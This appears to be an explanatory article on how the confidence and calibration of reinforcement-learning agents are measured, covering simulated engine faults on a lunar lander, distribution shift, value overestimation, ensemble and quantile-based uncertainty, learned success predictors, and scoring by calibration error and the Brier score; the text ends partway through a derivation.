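# Testing the confidence and calibration of reinforcement-learning agents in adversarial and shifted simulations

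## What does it mean to test an agent's confidence?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to earn more points, called rewards. Most agents learn in a simulator, a computer model of the task, and some later control real machines. An agent that performs very well in training can still fail when conditions change, and people who rely on it would like a warning beforehand. Testing an agent's confidence means checking whether any number it produces can serve as that warning, and how reliable that number is.

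The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* is a standard small test case. A simulated craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and must land on a pad. At each step the agent receives eight numbers (position, speed, tilt, rate of turn, and whether each leg touches the ground) and picks one of four actions: fire the main, left or right engine, or do nothing. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained an agent on this game until it averaged about 230 points, where 200 counts as a solution, and then simulated an engine fault. At step 166 of an episode, which can last up to 500 steps, the simulator starts replacing the agent's commands with one fixed engine action. In the most severe version, it replaces every command until the episode ends.

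We can test whether the craft still lands, whether anything in the agent or attached to it detects a problem, and whether the stated chance of landing, if there is one, matches the real chance.

Gadgil, Xin and Xu (2020), in *Solving The Lunar Lander Problem under Uncertainty using Reinforcement Learning*, tested how an agent lands with a milder fault, engines that fail to fire 20% of the time. Without retraining, their agent averaged more than 100 points, compared with more than 200 with sound engines. That is well short of a solution, and the average doesn't show how many craft landed and how many crashed. Mittag and colleagues built their benchmark to study whether the fault can be detected. Their detectors are separate programs fitted to 30 normal flights, and the better ones detect the stuck engine fairly well from the craft's unusual path. This agent doesn't state a percentage chance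 of landing, and explaining what it provides instead requires a few terms.

### Policy, return and value

A policy is the rule that turns an observation into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In current agents it is usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run of the task, and the return is the total reward the agent collects in it. On the lander's last step, the agent loses 100 points for crashing or gains 100 for coming to rest, whether or not the craft is on the pad. Smaller rewards earlier in the episode favour a slow, level approach, and the agent loses 0.3 points for each frame it fires the main engine.

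Training usually discounts later rewards, so that the return is

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

with γ a little below 1. Mittag and colleagues set it to 0.99, which means that 100 points for a landing a hundred steps away count for about 37 now. The agent's aim, in the formulation of the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is to choose the policy with the largest expected sum of rewards.

The value function is the agent's estimate of the return it will get from a given situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes value as a measure of long-run performance, whereas reward measures performance at the current moment. The lander's agent estimates a value for each of its four actions and normally takes the action with the highest one. These estimates are the closest thing it has to a forecast, and they are measured in points. A value of 150 could represent either a safe but clumsy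 landing or a gamble between a perfect landing and a crash.

### Why the tests run in simulators

Faults are easy to introduce in a simulation. *End-to-End Reinforcement Learning for Quadrupedal Jumping in Lunar Gravity* (2026) reports 10,000 simulated runs of a four-legged robot in which the joint commands cut out briefly at a random moment, to imitate a computer failure. Few laboratories would test a real robot this way. Simulated crashes damage no hardware, and Gadgil and colleagues say that an agent's performance during training does not matter in a simulation.

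Simulators can also repeat an episode exactly, because they generate their random numbers from a starting number called the seed, and the same seed reproduces the same initial push. Mittag and colleagues could therefore fly each faulty episode a second time without the fault. The two flights match until the engine sticks and then drift apart, so comparing them at the same time after that point means comparing different situations.

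Simulations are easy to repeat many times, which gives narrow error bars. In *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (2026), a simulated rocket landed in 96,656 of 100,000 episodes, with a 95% confidence interval from 96.54% to 96.77%. That interval covers sampling error inside the simulator, but not error from differences between the simulator and a real rocket.

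### Four things that come apart

Confidence here means any number that people read as the agent's certainty, whether about one action, a prediction, or the success of the episode. Calibration is how closely that number matches the actual success rate. If an agent is well calibrated, it succeeds in 80% of the episodes for which it forecasts an 80% chance of success. Discrimination is how well the number ranks successes above failures, or normal situations above abnormal ones, whatever its scale. Decision quality is how good the agent's actions are.

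Suppose the rocket carried a gauge that always showed a 96.7% chance of landing. Over those 100,000 episodes the gauge would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would be useless as a warning because it would show the same number before the 3,344 failures as before the successes. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a constant forecast equal to the average success rate is perfectly calibrated. It stays calibrated only while the mix of conditions stays the same. The rocket landed 98.84% of the time with the simulator's random weather at zero severity and 88.07% of the time in the most severe band, so if every episode fell in that band, the gauge would overstate the chance of landing by more than eight percentage points.

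Now suppose a different gauge reads 40% before every landing and 30% before every crash. It is very poorly calibrated, but it discriminates perfectly between the two outcomes. This is a better fault than the constant gauge's because an engineer with enough recorded outcomes can correct it by relabelling the scale, whereas no relabelling will make the constant gauge's readings differ between flights.

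An agent can also make good decisions with low confidence. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues construct a two-step task to show this. In the first step, one of two actions earns the reward, and the optimal policy always takes it. In the second step, the choice has no effect, and the policy picks each action half the time. Every episode succeeds, yet the policy's probability for its last action is 50%. They give the practical example of a robot arm moving with nothing in its grip, where a policy may assign similar probabilities to opening and closing the gripper without hurting its performance on the task.

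An agent can even cope with a fault it doesn't identify. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, 2026) simulates a floating platform with eight thrusters that has to reach a point and hold it. During training, the value function had access to the true state of the thrusters, but the policy never did. With four thrusters faulty, the resulting agent succeeded in 70.2% of episodes, compared with 4.8% for an agent trained without faults and 82.4% for one with full knowledge of the damage. A version that saw only the current observation, and so had no history from which to infer a fault, still succeeded in 66.4% of episodes, so the trained policy evidently doesn't need to diagnose faults during an episode to cope with them.

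Castan and Olivarez-Mendez also built a version that outputs a readable estimate of the damage. They attribute an 11-percentage-point drop in success to this reporting, but that figure comes from a comparison with their best agent, which has a different design. A network with the same design as the reporting version, but not trained to report, scored 64.4%, so the reporting itself accounts for roughly half the drop.

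### Chance and ignorance

An agent may be uncertain because it lacks training experience or because its environment involves chance. More data would reduce the first kind, called epistemic uncertainty, but not the second, called aleatoric uncertainty. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) defines the two in roughly this way for reinforcement learning. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces aleatoric uncertainty to random rewards, random state transitions, and randomness in the policy.

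A lander trained in wind has aleatoric uncertainty about the next gust and epistemic uncertainty about a stuck engine, which it did not encounter in training. If gusts wreck one flight in five, an agent with complete knowledge of the wind should still forecast an 80% chance of landing safely, and further training will not improve that forecast. If an agent forecasts 80% in unfamiliar conditions, that is a reason to collect data or hand over control.

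The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty blurs when an agent can gather more information. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) relays the example of a chatbot deciding whether to ask a follow-up question. Its uncertainty is irreducible at that moment but could be reduced by asking, so either label fits. The same difficulty arises in physical systems. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez suspect that passive motion history cannot reveal a thruster that has jammed open, and that the agent would need to make deliberate test movements. The position paper *Position* (2025) acknowledges that the two terms have conflicting definitions but keeps them, provided that authors define them each time. The definitions above apply here.

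### Why acting in sequence makes it harder

An image classifier's label can be checked at once, but the lander takes up to several hundred actions and is judged only at the end. No one can mark step 80 as right or wrong by itself, since its merit depends on the steps that follow. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues say that this delayed outcome and the dependence among decisions separate the sequential problem from the ordinary one. They define success as a return above some threshold, and the choice of threshold affects whether a forecast is calibrated. For example, a lander that comes to rest far from the pad has survived but may fall short of 200 points, so a forecast can be calibrated for survival but badly off for solving the episode.

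An agent's action also helps to determine everything it observes afterwards, whereas the classifier's answer has no effect on the next picture. With the engine stuck, each useless command leaves the craft a little further from the states the agent encountered in training. A confidence signal therefore has to work on the run of unfamiliar observations that follows a single fault.

### Five places where the simulated world can change

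Distribution shift is a difference between an agent's training and test conditions. Out-of-distribution (OOD) describes conditions not represented in training. Neither term specifies what changed. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits one step of interaction into five components, any of which can change. The paper tests a change to each in a grid world, a 30-by-30 board on which the agent walks to a goal around obstacles. The table gives corresponding examples for the lander.

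| Component | Change in the grid world of Wibowo and colleagues | Counterpart on the lander |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | A harder push at the start |
| Observation | The field of view shifts by one cell along both axes | Noise on the position reading |
| Execution of the policy | The network's action scores get rounded | The network runs on low-precision hardware |
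| Dynamics | Obstacles move one cell per step instead of standing still | Different gravity, or wind |
| Reward | New points for moving, collisions and reaching the goal | A higher price for fuel |

The stuck engine belongs under dynamics in this scheme, though it looks like a failure of execution. Wibowo and colleagues reserve execution for whatever alters the policy's own output, such as rounding or hardware. They count noise added after that output as a change in how the world responds, and a stuck engine acts at the same point. For them, a shift must also be a change of rule, so obstacles that always move by the same rule cause no shift, even though they produce new observations at every step.

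Results for one component are a poor guide to results for another. Wibowo and colleagues cite figures from the benchmark Robust-Gymnasium in which an agent controlling a simulated running robot loses 84% of its return under a certain amount of noise on its observations and 34% under nominally the same amount on its actions, though equal noise settings need not be equally severe. In the grid world, where agents kept learning after the change, the ranking of two common learning algorithms, DQN and PPO, depended on what changed. When the obstacles started moving, DQN recovered to 91% success by the end of the run and PPO to only 40%. After the shift in the field of view, PPO finished at 90% and DQN at 61%. These success rates are averages of five runs with wide variation, so the exact gaps deserve little weight, but a claim that an agent is "robust to shift" has no clear meaning unless it specifies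 the shift.

### Shifted, augmented and adversarial tests

Tests differ in where the change is made and in how the tester chooses it. In a test with a given shift, the tester sets the new conditions, or a range to draw them from, without regard to how this particular agent performs. Examples include the rocket's weather bands and engines that fail 20% of the time.

Data augmentation alters the inputs, for example by cropping an image or adding noise, without changing the environment. Gadgil and colleagues added random error to the lander's horizontal position. When the craft was just to the right of the pad, at 0.05 units, about 16% of readings placed it on the left, where the opposite action is correct. Their agent had to fly on those readings, so the test was also an observation shift. Editing a stored recording is a weaker test because the agent cannot respond to the changes. Mittag and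 colleagues edit recordings to imitate noisy, missing or delayed sensor data, which can show whether a detector detects the fault but not whether the craft would have landed. They ran the stuck-engine fault live, because changing the actions in a recording would leave a flight path that the new actions could not have produced.

An adversarial scenario is one found by searching for conditions that make the agent fail. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Planetary Landing* (Leiva-Vélez, Gaston-Rozado and colleagues, 2026) first trained a simulated lunar lander under random disturbances (outside forces, misaligned thrust and loss of engine efficiency). It then trained a second agent to control the same disturbances within the same limits, rewarding it for the lander's final distance from the pad. The second agent found sequences of disturbances that markedly worsened landings that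 had looked sound in random tests, even though the lander's observations included the disturbances. The work is preliminary and treats the craft as a single point, but its warning that random sampling alone may overestimate an agent's resilience is plausible well beyond this case. A search can also miss failures. *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023) used 30 separate sampling runs of 1,000 samples each to explore several isolated kinds of failure in a simulated lander.

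An agent is calibrated only with respect to a particular mix of episodes, and an adversarial search for failures deliberately changes that mix. If someone kept only the failures from the rocket's 100,000 episodes, they would have 3,344 cases in which a gauge read 96.7% before the rocket was lost, even though the gauge was calibrated over the full set. Those failures can still fairly test discrimination, which is whether the gauge read lower on those flights than on the ones that landed.

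## Where can an agent's confidence be read?

Few agents output an estimate of their chance of success, so researchers infer confidence from numbers the agent already computes, such as its action probabilities, or train extra networks to estimate it. Researchers use six kinds of signal, which differ in what they measure and how much computation they need. Any of them can indicate high confidence before a failure or low confidence during a success.

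### Action probabilities

Many policies give a probability to every available action before choosing one. Reading those probabilities costs nothing, and there are three common ways to reduce them to a single number: the largest probability, the gap between the two largest, and the entropy,

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over the actions. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability, and it peaks when all actions are equally likely. The table works through three cases for an agent with four actions, using natural logarithms.

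| Action probabilities | Largest | Gap between best two | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.17 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.79 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |

In the top row, the favoured action adds about 0.03 to the entropy and each of the others adds about 0.046. By every measure, this agent looks certain and the one in the bottom row looks uncertain. The agent in the middle row gives almost no probability to two of its actions, but the gap doesn't show that.

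In *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) used only the entropy of an agent's policy to detect unfamiliar situations. Acting well usually means acting non-randomly, so training should lower the entropy in states the agent encounters, while nothing lowers it in other states. If every familiar state ended up with lower entropy than every unfamiliar one, a single cut-off would separate them perfectly.

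The test used CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels, and agents trained by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO trains a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic) and keeps each change to the policy small. Each agent trained on only four levels. Eight of the 40 training runs reached the maximum return, and the test included only the agents from those runs. Each agent then played its four training levels and newly generated ones, and the detector scored each screen by the policy's entropy, with no further fitting.

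Entropy did fall during training, but the detector worked better with a copy of the policy saved after the first update than with the final policy. Across the eight runs, a random screen from the new levels had higher entropy than a random familiar screen 71% to 78% of the time with the early copy and 52% to 76% of the time with the final policy (chance is 50%). The early copy had hardly begun to learn the game, so its advantage is hard to attribute to the hypothesized mechanism.

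PPO often includes an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy during training for keeping its probabilities spread out, so that it keeps exploring. Confidence read from those probabilities therefore depends partly on the weight the programmer gave the bonus. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022), in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization*, set this weight to 0.2 in one Atari game, Seaquest, and 0.01 in three others. They also point out that a low top probability may only mean that two actions are equally good. In their Atari tests, neither the top probability nor the entropy was much better than chance at identifying unfamiliar states.

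Entropy is useless as a measure of confidence for some policies. In every state, a deterministic policy gives one action a probability of 1, so its entropy is always zero. Robots usually need continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, and the PPO agents of Bykovets and colleagues draw each torque from a bell curve. The network sets the centre of the curve, but the width is the same in every state. Since the entropy of a bell curve depends only on its width, it is the same whether the robot is walking or falling over.

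Agents like the lander's have values for their actions but no probabilities. In *Reducing Reward Dependence in RL Through Adaptive Confidence Discounting*, Satici and Roberts (2025) convert the values to probabilities with the softmax formula, p(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q, and compute their entropy. They use this entropy during training to decide when the agent should request a costly reward. The probabilities depend on the units of reward. If the lander's four values are 150, 149, 148 and 147 points, the best action gets a probability of 64%. If we count the same rewards in hundreds of points, it gets 25%, and the agent appears to have no preference, though it would make the same choice.

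### The value function

The value function can also be read without extra training, because most training methods already learn one. It normally forecasts points, but if the only reward is one point for success at the end and there is no discounting, the value is the probability of success. With discounting, the two no longer match, because discounting lowers the value of a distant success even when it is certain.

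The more serious trouble is a bias toward optimism. Agents that keep a value for each action usually learn by Q-learning, which adjusts the value of the last action toward a target,

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, s′. The values are estimates with errors in them, and the maximum tends to pick an action whose error is positive. Suppose that all four of the lander's actions are worth 100 points, and that each estimate is off by a random amount between −10 and +10. The estimates are right on average, but the largest of the four will be about 106. In general, with m equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the excess is ε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

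This can happen even when the errors aren't random. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if all m actions are equally good and the errors cancel out across them, the highest estimate is still too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)), where C is the average squared error. For example, if the errors are +2, +2, +2 and −6, their average square is 12, so the bound is √(12/3) = 2, which is also the actual overestimate. Training then uses the inflated value as a target for the previous state, so the excess spreads backward through the episode.

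Van Hasselt and colleagues compared the values that DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, gave to states in six Atari games with the discounted returns its trained policy then collected. The values were consistently too high, in some games vastly, even though the games were deterministic. They call this "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty", since nothing in a single value shows that it is inflated. The excess varies between actions, so it can change which action the agent chooses, whereas a uniform excess would only make its forecast wrong. In two games, scores dropped when the overestimation set in.

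Their remedy, Double DQN, uses one network to pick the best next action and an older copy to value it, so that an overestimate in one is less likely to be repeated in the other. But the older copy is not independent, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the fix as partial. Actor-critic agents have a related problem. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* explains that each policy update favors actions the critic rates highly, including those it rates highly by mistake. The method subtracts a multiple of the critic's estimated spread from the training target, which controls overestimation by deliberately biasing the critic's estimates downward. Anyone who uses these estimates as forecasts should therefore check for both overestimation and underestimation.

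### Disagreement between networks

A single value of 150 gives no hint of how well training has supported it. One way to find out is to train several networks from different random starting points and compare them. In states with plenty of training data, the data force the networks to agree. Elsewhere they're free to differ. The usual measure is the variance of their outputs,

σ² = (1/N) Σ (f_k − f̄)²,

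where f_k is the output of network k and f̄ the average. Suppose five networks forecast 148, 149, 150, 151 and 152 points in one state and 40, 90, 150, 210 and 260 in another. Both averages are 150, but the standard deviation is 1.4 in the first state and 79 in the second.

An ensemble of N networks takes about N times as much compute to train and run as a single network. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the size of σ, the ensemble's disagreement, depends on the task, so a reading of 79 can't be interpreted without knowing what is normal for that agent. Ensemble estimates also typically mix epistemic uncertainty, which reflects the agent's ignorance, with aleatoric uncertainty, according to *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

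Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute for an ensemble of separately trained networks and needs less computation. It uses one network, switches off a random selection of its units on each pass, and treats the variation between passes as disagreement. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026), which combines the two methods, describes dropout as exploring the neighbourhood of one solution, whereas separately trained networks can reach quite different solutions. If the single network has learned something wrong, its dropout variants are likely to share the mistake.

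Disagreement can be measured on actions as well as values, and measuring it on actions helps with the ambiguous middle row of the table. *Uncertainty-Driven Self-Play for Robust Multi-Agent Driving Policies* (2026) runs five dropout passes and measures their disagreement by mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the passes. With two passes, for example, if both give 0.49, 0.49, 0.01 and 0.01, the result is zero because they agree that the first two actions are about equally good. If one pass instead puts 0.97 on the first action and the other puts 0.97 on the second, the averaged probabilities are the same, but the result is 0.79 − 0.17 = 0.62. The driving agents use this signal only in training. At evaluation they run as ordinary single-pass networks, which saves computation but gives no confidence reading.

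How much dropout or an ensemble improves on a single network may depend on the situation. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) compared seven estimators on EGO4D, a collection of first-person video. When used to decide whether to act or defer, dropout entropy gave the same decision as a single network's entropy 98.1% of the time, and the entropy of a three-network ensemble did so 99.5% of the time. The comparison covers conditions in which the model was already competent, and the task was labelling video rather than earning reward over an episode. Still, it suggests that any advantage of an ensemble lies in unfamiliar conditions.

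### Fitting disagreement to PPO

Ensembles are hard to combine with PPO because PPO learns only from episodes its current policy has just produced. Four policies that disagree will visit different states, so each learns partly from experience the others produced. If they agree closely, their disagreement is uninformative. Bykovets and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between return and the detection of unfamiliar states.

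Their compromise is a method called Masksembles, borrowed from image recognition. It draws up a small fixed set of masks, four in their tests, each of which switches off a different part of one network. The resulting subnetworks share some of their units, and a setting controls how much they overlap. During training, each subnetwork acts in its own group of parallel simulators, all the experience goes into a common pool, and a single loss computed on that pool updates every subnetwork. When the agent has a discrete set of actions, the four subnetworks vote. Policy uncertainty is the standard deviation of the subnetworks' outputs for each action, averaged over the actions:

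U_policy(s) = (1/N) Σ_i std(π¹(a_i|s), …, π⁴(a_i|s)).

Value uncertainty is the standard deviation of their four value estimates.

Methods for estimating confidence lowered the agent's return on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. The ordinary agent averaged about 5,190 points, compared with 4,885 for Masksembles, 2,471 for dropout and 989 for a full ensemble. Ensembles have done better with value-based methods, so this weakness may be specific to PPO and its relatives. Training the ensemble's four networks entirely separately did not solve the problem. On a simulated swimmer, separately trained policies averaged 171 points when they acted alone and 0.4 when the agent combined their actions, because the combination produced incoherent movement.

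Good results from disagreement can also be misleading. The ensemble for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, separated familiar from unfamiliar states almost perfectly because its normal episodes varied so little that almost anything else stood out. Its policy had collapsed, averaging 129 points against 2,959 for the ordinary agent. On Ant, value uncertainty was high when the robot was off the ground, including at the start of each normal episode, when it drops into the scene.

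Bykovets and colleagues count a state as familiar only if it is close to those the current policy visits, because a network updated only on those states tends to forget the rest. If an agent often crashed early in training and then learned to avoid crashing, its network's outputs may be unreliable when it starts to crash again.

### The spread of predicted returns

An ordinary value function gives only the average return. Distributional agents learn the whole range of returns that might follow an action, commonly as a set of quantiles. The 25% quantile, for example, is the value that the return falls below a quarter of the time. Learning quantiles requires a larger output layer but not a second network. The spread between them is an obvious candidate for a confidence signal.

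Stan's (2025) bachelor's thesis, *Detecting Environment Changes via Quantile Spread in Quantile Regression Deep-Q Networks*, tested quantile spread on CartPole, a game in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. CartPole has no randomness once an episode has started, so the spread reflects the network's own limits and not chance. Stan trained an agent with a pole of length 0.5, then measured the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles with other poles. The spread rose from 0.19 at the training length to 2.64 at length 2, then fell to 1.45 at length 10 and 1.03 at length 20, even though these poles differed most from the training pole. At length 0.1, the spread was three times its normal value, but the agent still balanced the pole for the full 500 steps. The spread was a sign that conditions had changed, but a poor guide to how much they had changed or whether the agent could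 handle them.

The spread of an agent's return distribution is hard to read as confidence for two reasons. First, a narrow spread means only that the return is predictable, and a craft that is bound to crash also has a narrow distribution, around a low return. Second, the quantiles are estimates. In unfamiliar states, their errors can make the distribution look wider or narrower than it is, so the agent's lack of knowledge can be mistaken for randomness in the return.

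Clements, Van Delft and colleagues (2019), in *Estimating Risk and Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two by using several distributional networks. For a given state and action, let y_i(θ) be quantile i according to a network with parameters θ. Then

epistemic = average over i of [variance over θ of y_i(θ)],

aleatoric = variance over i of [average over θ of y_i(θ)].

The epistemic part is how much each quantile varies across the networks. The aleatoric part is how spread out the quantiles are after each is averaged over the networks. The two add up to the total variance.

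Estimating epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty properly would take many networks, but Clements and colleagues show that two are enough for estimates that are right on average. The epistemic estimate is half the mean squared difference between the two networks' quantiles, and the aleatoric estimate is the covariance between those quantiles. Suppose network A gives a low, middle and high quantile of 140, 150 and 160 points, and network B gives 50, 150 and 250. The variance of the quantiles is 67 for A and 6,667 for B, so a user who had only B would conclude that the environment was highly random. Together, the two networks give an aleatoric estimate of 667 and an epistemic estimate of 2,700, so most of the apparent randomness is disagreement between the networks.

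One experiment compared two risk-averse agents on a small grid with a cliff. The path along the edge has an expected return of 4.8, but wind knocks the agent off with a probability of 5%. The safe path always returns 4. One agent measured risk by the raw variance of the quantiles, and the other used the separated estimate. Both learned to take the safe path, but the first overestimated the randomness, took longer to identify that path and fell more often during training.

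The separation has limits. The networks learn from targets that are themselves predictions about the next state, so the epistemic part measures ignorance about one step rather than the rest of the episode, as Clements and colleagues acknowledge. The networks can also all agree on a wrong prediction. *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for the distance between the predictions and their training target, so that a shared error counts as uncertainty. This is useful for choosing which experiences to learn from, but an agent flying without a reward signal after training has no target to compare its predictions with.

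### A learned model of the environment

Some agents learn to predict what the environment will do next. Given the present state and an action, the model outputs the next state, and often the reward. Two confidence signals come from this. Prediction error compares the forecast with what then happened. Model disagreement compares the forecasts of several models with one another. Sequeira and Gervasio (2023), in *IXDRL*, turn disagreement into a familiarity score,

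F = 1 − (2/K²) Σ d(s_i, s_j),

where K is the number of models, s_i is the next state according to model i, and d is a distance between 0 and 1, summed over all pairs. Complete agreement gives a familiarity of 1.

Disagreement among the models can be measured before the agent acts, whereas prediction error is available only one step later. But prediction error can catch faults that disagreement misses. At the moment the lander's engine sticks, the craft's position, speed and command are all still ordinary, so the models will all forecast an ordinary response and agree with one another. Only comparing the forecasts with the craft's actual movement reveals the fault. Mittag and colleagues tested a wider set of detectors and found that no single one was best for every fault. For the detector that did best on changed dynamics, there was also the question of how long it took to raise the alarm.

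Prediction error has its own weakness, called the noisy-TV problem after a thought experiment about a screen showing random static. No model can predict static, so the error stays high however long the agent watches, and a system that treats error as novelty will flag the static as new. Gusty wind could cause similar false alarms for a lander.

The extra computation this signal requires depends on the agent. Some algorithms already train an ensemble of models, so the signal adds almost no computation. *UNIQ* describes one such algorithm, MOPO, which subtracts the models' disagreement from the reward so that the policy learns to stay in situations where the models agree. For other agents, the ensemble has to be trained separately. In either case, the signal measures uncertainty about the next state, not the outcome. The models may agree about a craft that is falling too fast to stop, because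 the way it is moving is familiar from training.

### A trained success predictor

The remaining approach is to train a success predictor, a function that takes the history of an episode up to the present step and outputs the probability that the episode will succeed. Training it requires running the finished policy many times and labeling each episode a success or a failure.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues compare two ways of using those labels. The Monte Carlo method pulls the prediction at every step toward the final outcome, 1 or 0. The temporal-difference method pulls the prediction at each step toward the prediction at the next step, and only the last one toward the outcome, by minimising

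Σ (f(h_t) − f(h_t+1))² + (f(h_T) − y)²,

where h_t is the history up to step t, T is the last step and y is the outcome. Reinforcement learning has long used this second method to train value functions, and the paper proves that the connection is exact. The predictor of total reward with the smallest expected squared error is the reward collected so far plus the value of what remains.

The inputs can be anything recorded during the episode. A "black box" predictor, in the paper's terms, uses only the policy's action probabilities, which are sometimes all that a commercial model exposes. It learns from the labelled episodes which patterns of probabilities tended to precede failure, rather than automatically treating a low probability as a bad sign. A "white box" predictor also uses the activity inside the network. The policies here are vision-language-action models, large robot policies that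 turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, not from reward.

Collecting labelled episodes takes the most work. One of the real-robot datasets in the paper has 532 runs over 8 tasks, and another has 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. A very reliable agent needs many episodes to produce enough failures. The simulated rocket failed about 3.3% of the time, so collecting 30 failures would take around 900 episodes. The predictor is also specific to the policy and conditions that produced its data, but a neural network will still output a number between 0 and 1 for a situation unlike anything in its training data.

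### Competence profiles

Each signal measures something different, so one option is to show several side by side. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) presents five such measures for an agent in the strategy game StarCraft II, and Sequeira and Gervasio extended the set to seven. Each measure takes a value between −1 and 1 at every step, and the averages form a profile of the agent.

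Confidence is one of the scheme's seven dimensions and refers only to the choice of action. It equals 1 − 2J, where J is the entropy divided by its maximum. The four-action agent with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 scores 0.76, and the agent with four equal probabilities scores −1. Value is the value function's output, rescaled so that the lowest and highest readings in the recorded episodes become −1 and 1. A value of 1 therefore marks the highest-valued state in those recordings, which may not be a good one. Familiarity is the model agreement described above. The other dimensions cover the randomness of returns, sudden changes in value, and rewards that don't match the value function's predictions.

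Riskiness is meant to show how much depends on choosing correctly. For agents with action values, it is the difference between the highest and lowest values. If the lander's actions are worth 150, 149, 148 and 147 points, a wrong choice loses at most three points, but if one is worth −90, a wrong choice could be disastrous. For agents with only action probabilities, riskiness is the gap between the two highest probabilities. The 0.97 agent has a riskiness of 0.92, and as Sequeira and Gervasio say, the result usually resembles confidence. This version shows how strongly the policy prefers an action, and it reflects the stakes only if the policy's preferences do.

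The profile of one agent shows why it helps to keep the dimensions separate. The agent controlled Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward by hopping forward. It performed very well, averaging 3,415 points with little variation over 1,000 episodes. Its value was high and its familiarity was close to 1, but its average confidence was −0.8. Sequeira and Gervasio examined the joints separately and found that confidence in controlling the foot rose as the robot prepared to jump and was lowest in mid-air, where moving the foot has little effect. An operator who saw only the confidence reading would have worried about a competent agent, especially when its choices mattered least. The profile doesn't combine its dimensions into a chance of success, so the operator still has to judge what a given pattern implies.

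### Uncertain action, certain success

In the two-step task of Francis-Meretzki and colleagues, only the first choice matters. The task isolates what happens in Hopper's mid-air moments. Let a′ be the first-step action that earns the task's single point, and a the other action.

The policy's entropy is 0 at the start. In the second state it is log 2, about 0.69, the highest possible with two actions, and the gap between the actions is zero. Confidence drops from 1 to −1 on Sequeira and Gervasio's scale. The agent already has its point by then, so a monitor that called for human help whenever the top probability fell to 50% would interrupt only successful episodes. The policy is already optimal, so it has no flaw for more training to correct.

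The value function is 1 at the start but 0 in the second state, because no reward remains to be collected. Its value there gives a correct forecast only when added to the point already earned. A success predictor trained on labelled episodes would learn to output 1 in both states, because every episode in its data ended in success.

Now suppose training had gone wrong and the policy always took action a at the start. Its top probability there would still be 1 and its entropy still 0, but every episode would fail. Its action probabilities would match the perfect agent's, except with a and a′ swapped at the start. Certainty about an action therefore doesn't imply certainty about success, and we can relate the two only with a record of how episodes ended.

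## How is a confidence signal scored?

Testers score a confidence signal using a record of finished episodes, each with a reading and an outcome. Suppose an agent's success predictor has only two readings, 0.9 and 0.5, and a tester notes the reading at the start of each of 100 episodes in normal conditions. It is 0.9 in 80 episodes, of which 72 succeed, and 0.5 in the other 20, of which 10 succeed. In the next 100 episodes, run under changed conditions, the predictor gives each reading as often as before, but only 40 of the 80 episodes at 0.9 and 4 of the 20 at 0.5 succeed. The overall success rate has fallen from 82% to 44% with no change in the mix of readings.

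### Calibration error and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between forecast and success rate. The tester sorts the episodes into groups of similar forecasts, called bins, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) |f̄_k − ȳ_k|,

where n_k is the number of episodes in bin k, N the total, f̄_k the average forecast in the bin and ȳ_k its success rate. In normal conditions both gaps are zero, so the ECE is 0. After the shift the gaps are 0.4 and 0.3, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.38.

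The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each forecast f and its outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

BS = (1/N) Σ (f_i − y_i)².

Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the episode succeeds and 0.81 if it fails, and a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. The normal episodes average (72 × 0.01 + 8 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.25)/100 = 0.122, and the shifted ones average (40 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81 + 20 × 0.25)/100 = 0.378.

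The score splits into two parts. Let η be the success rate among episodes that share a forecast. If we write f − y as (f − η) + (η − y) and square it, the cross term averages to zero, because the outcomes in each group average to η. That leaves

BS = average of (f − η)² + average of η(1 − η).

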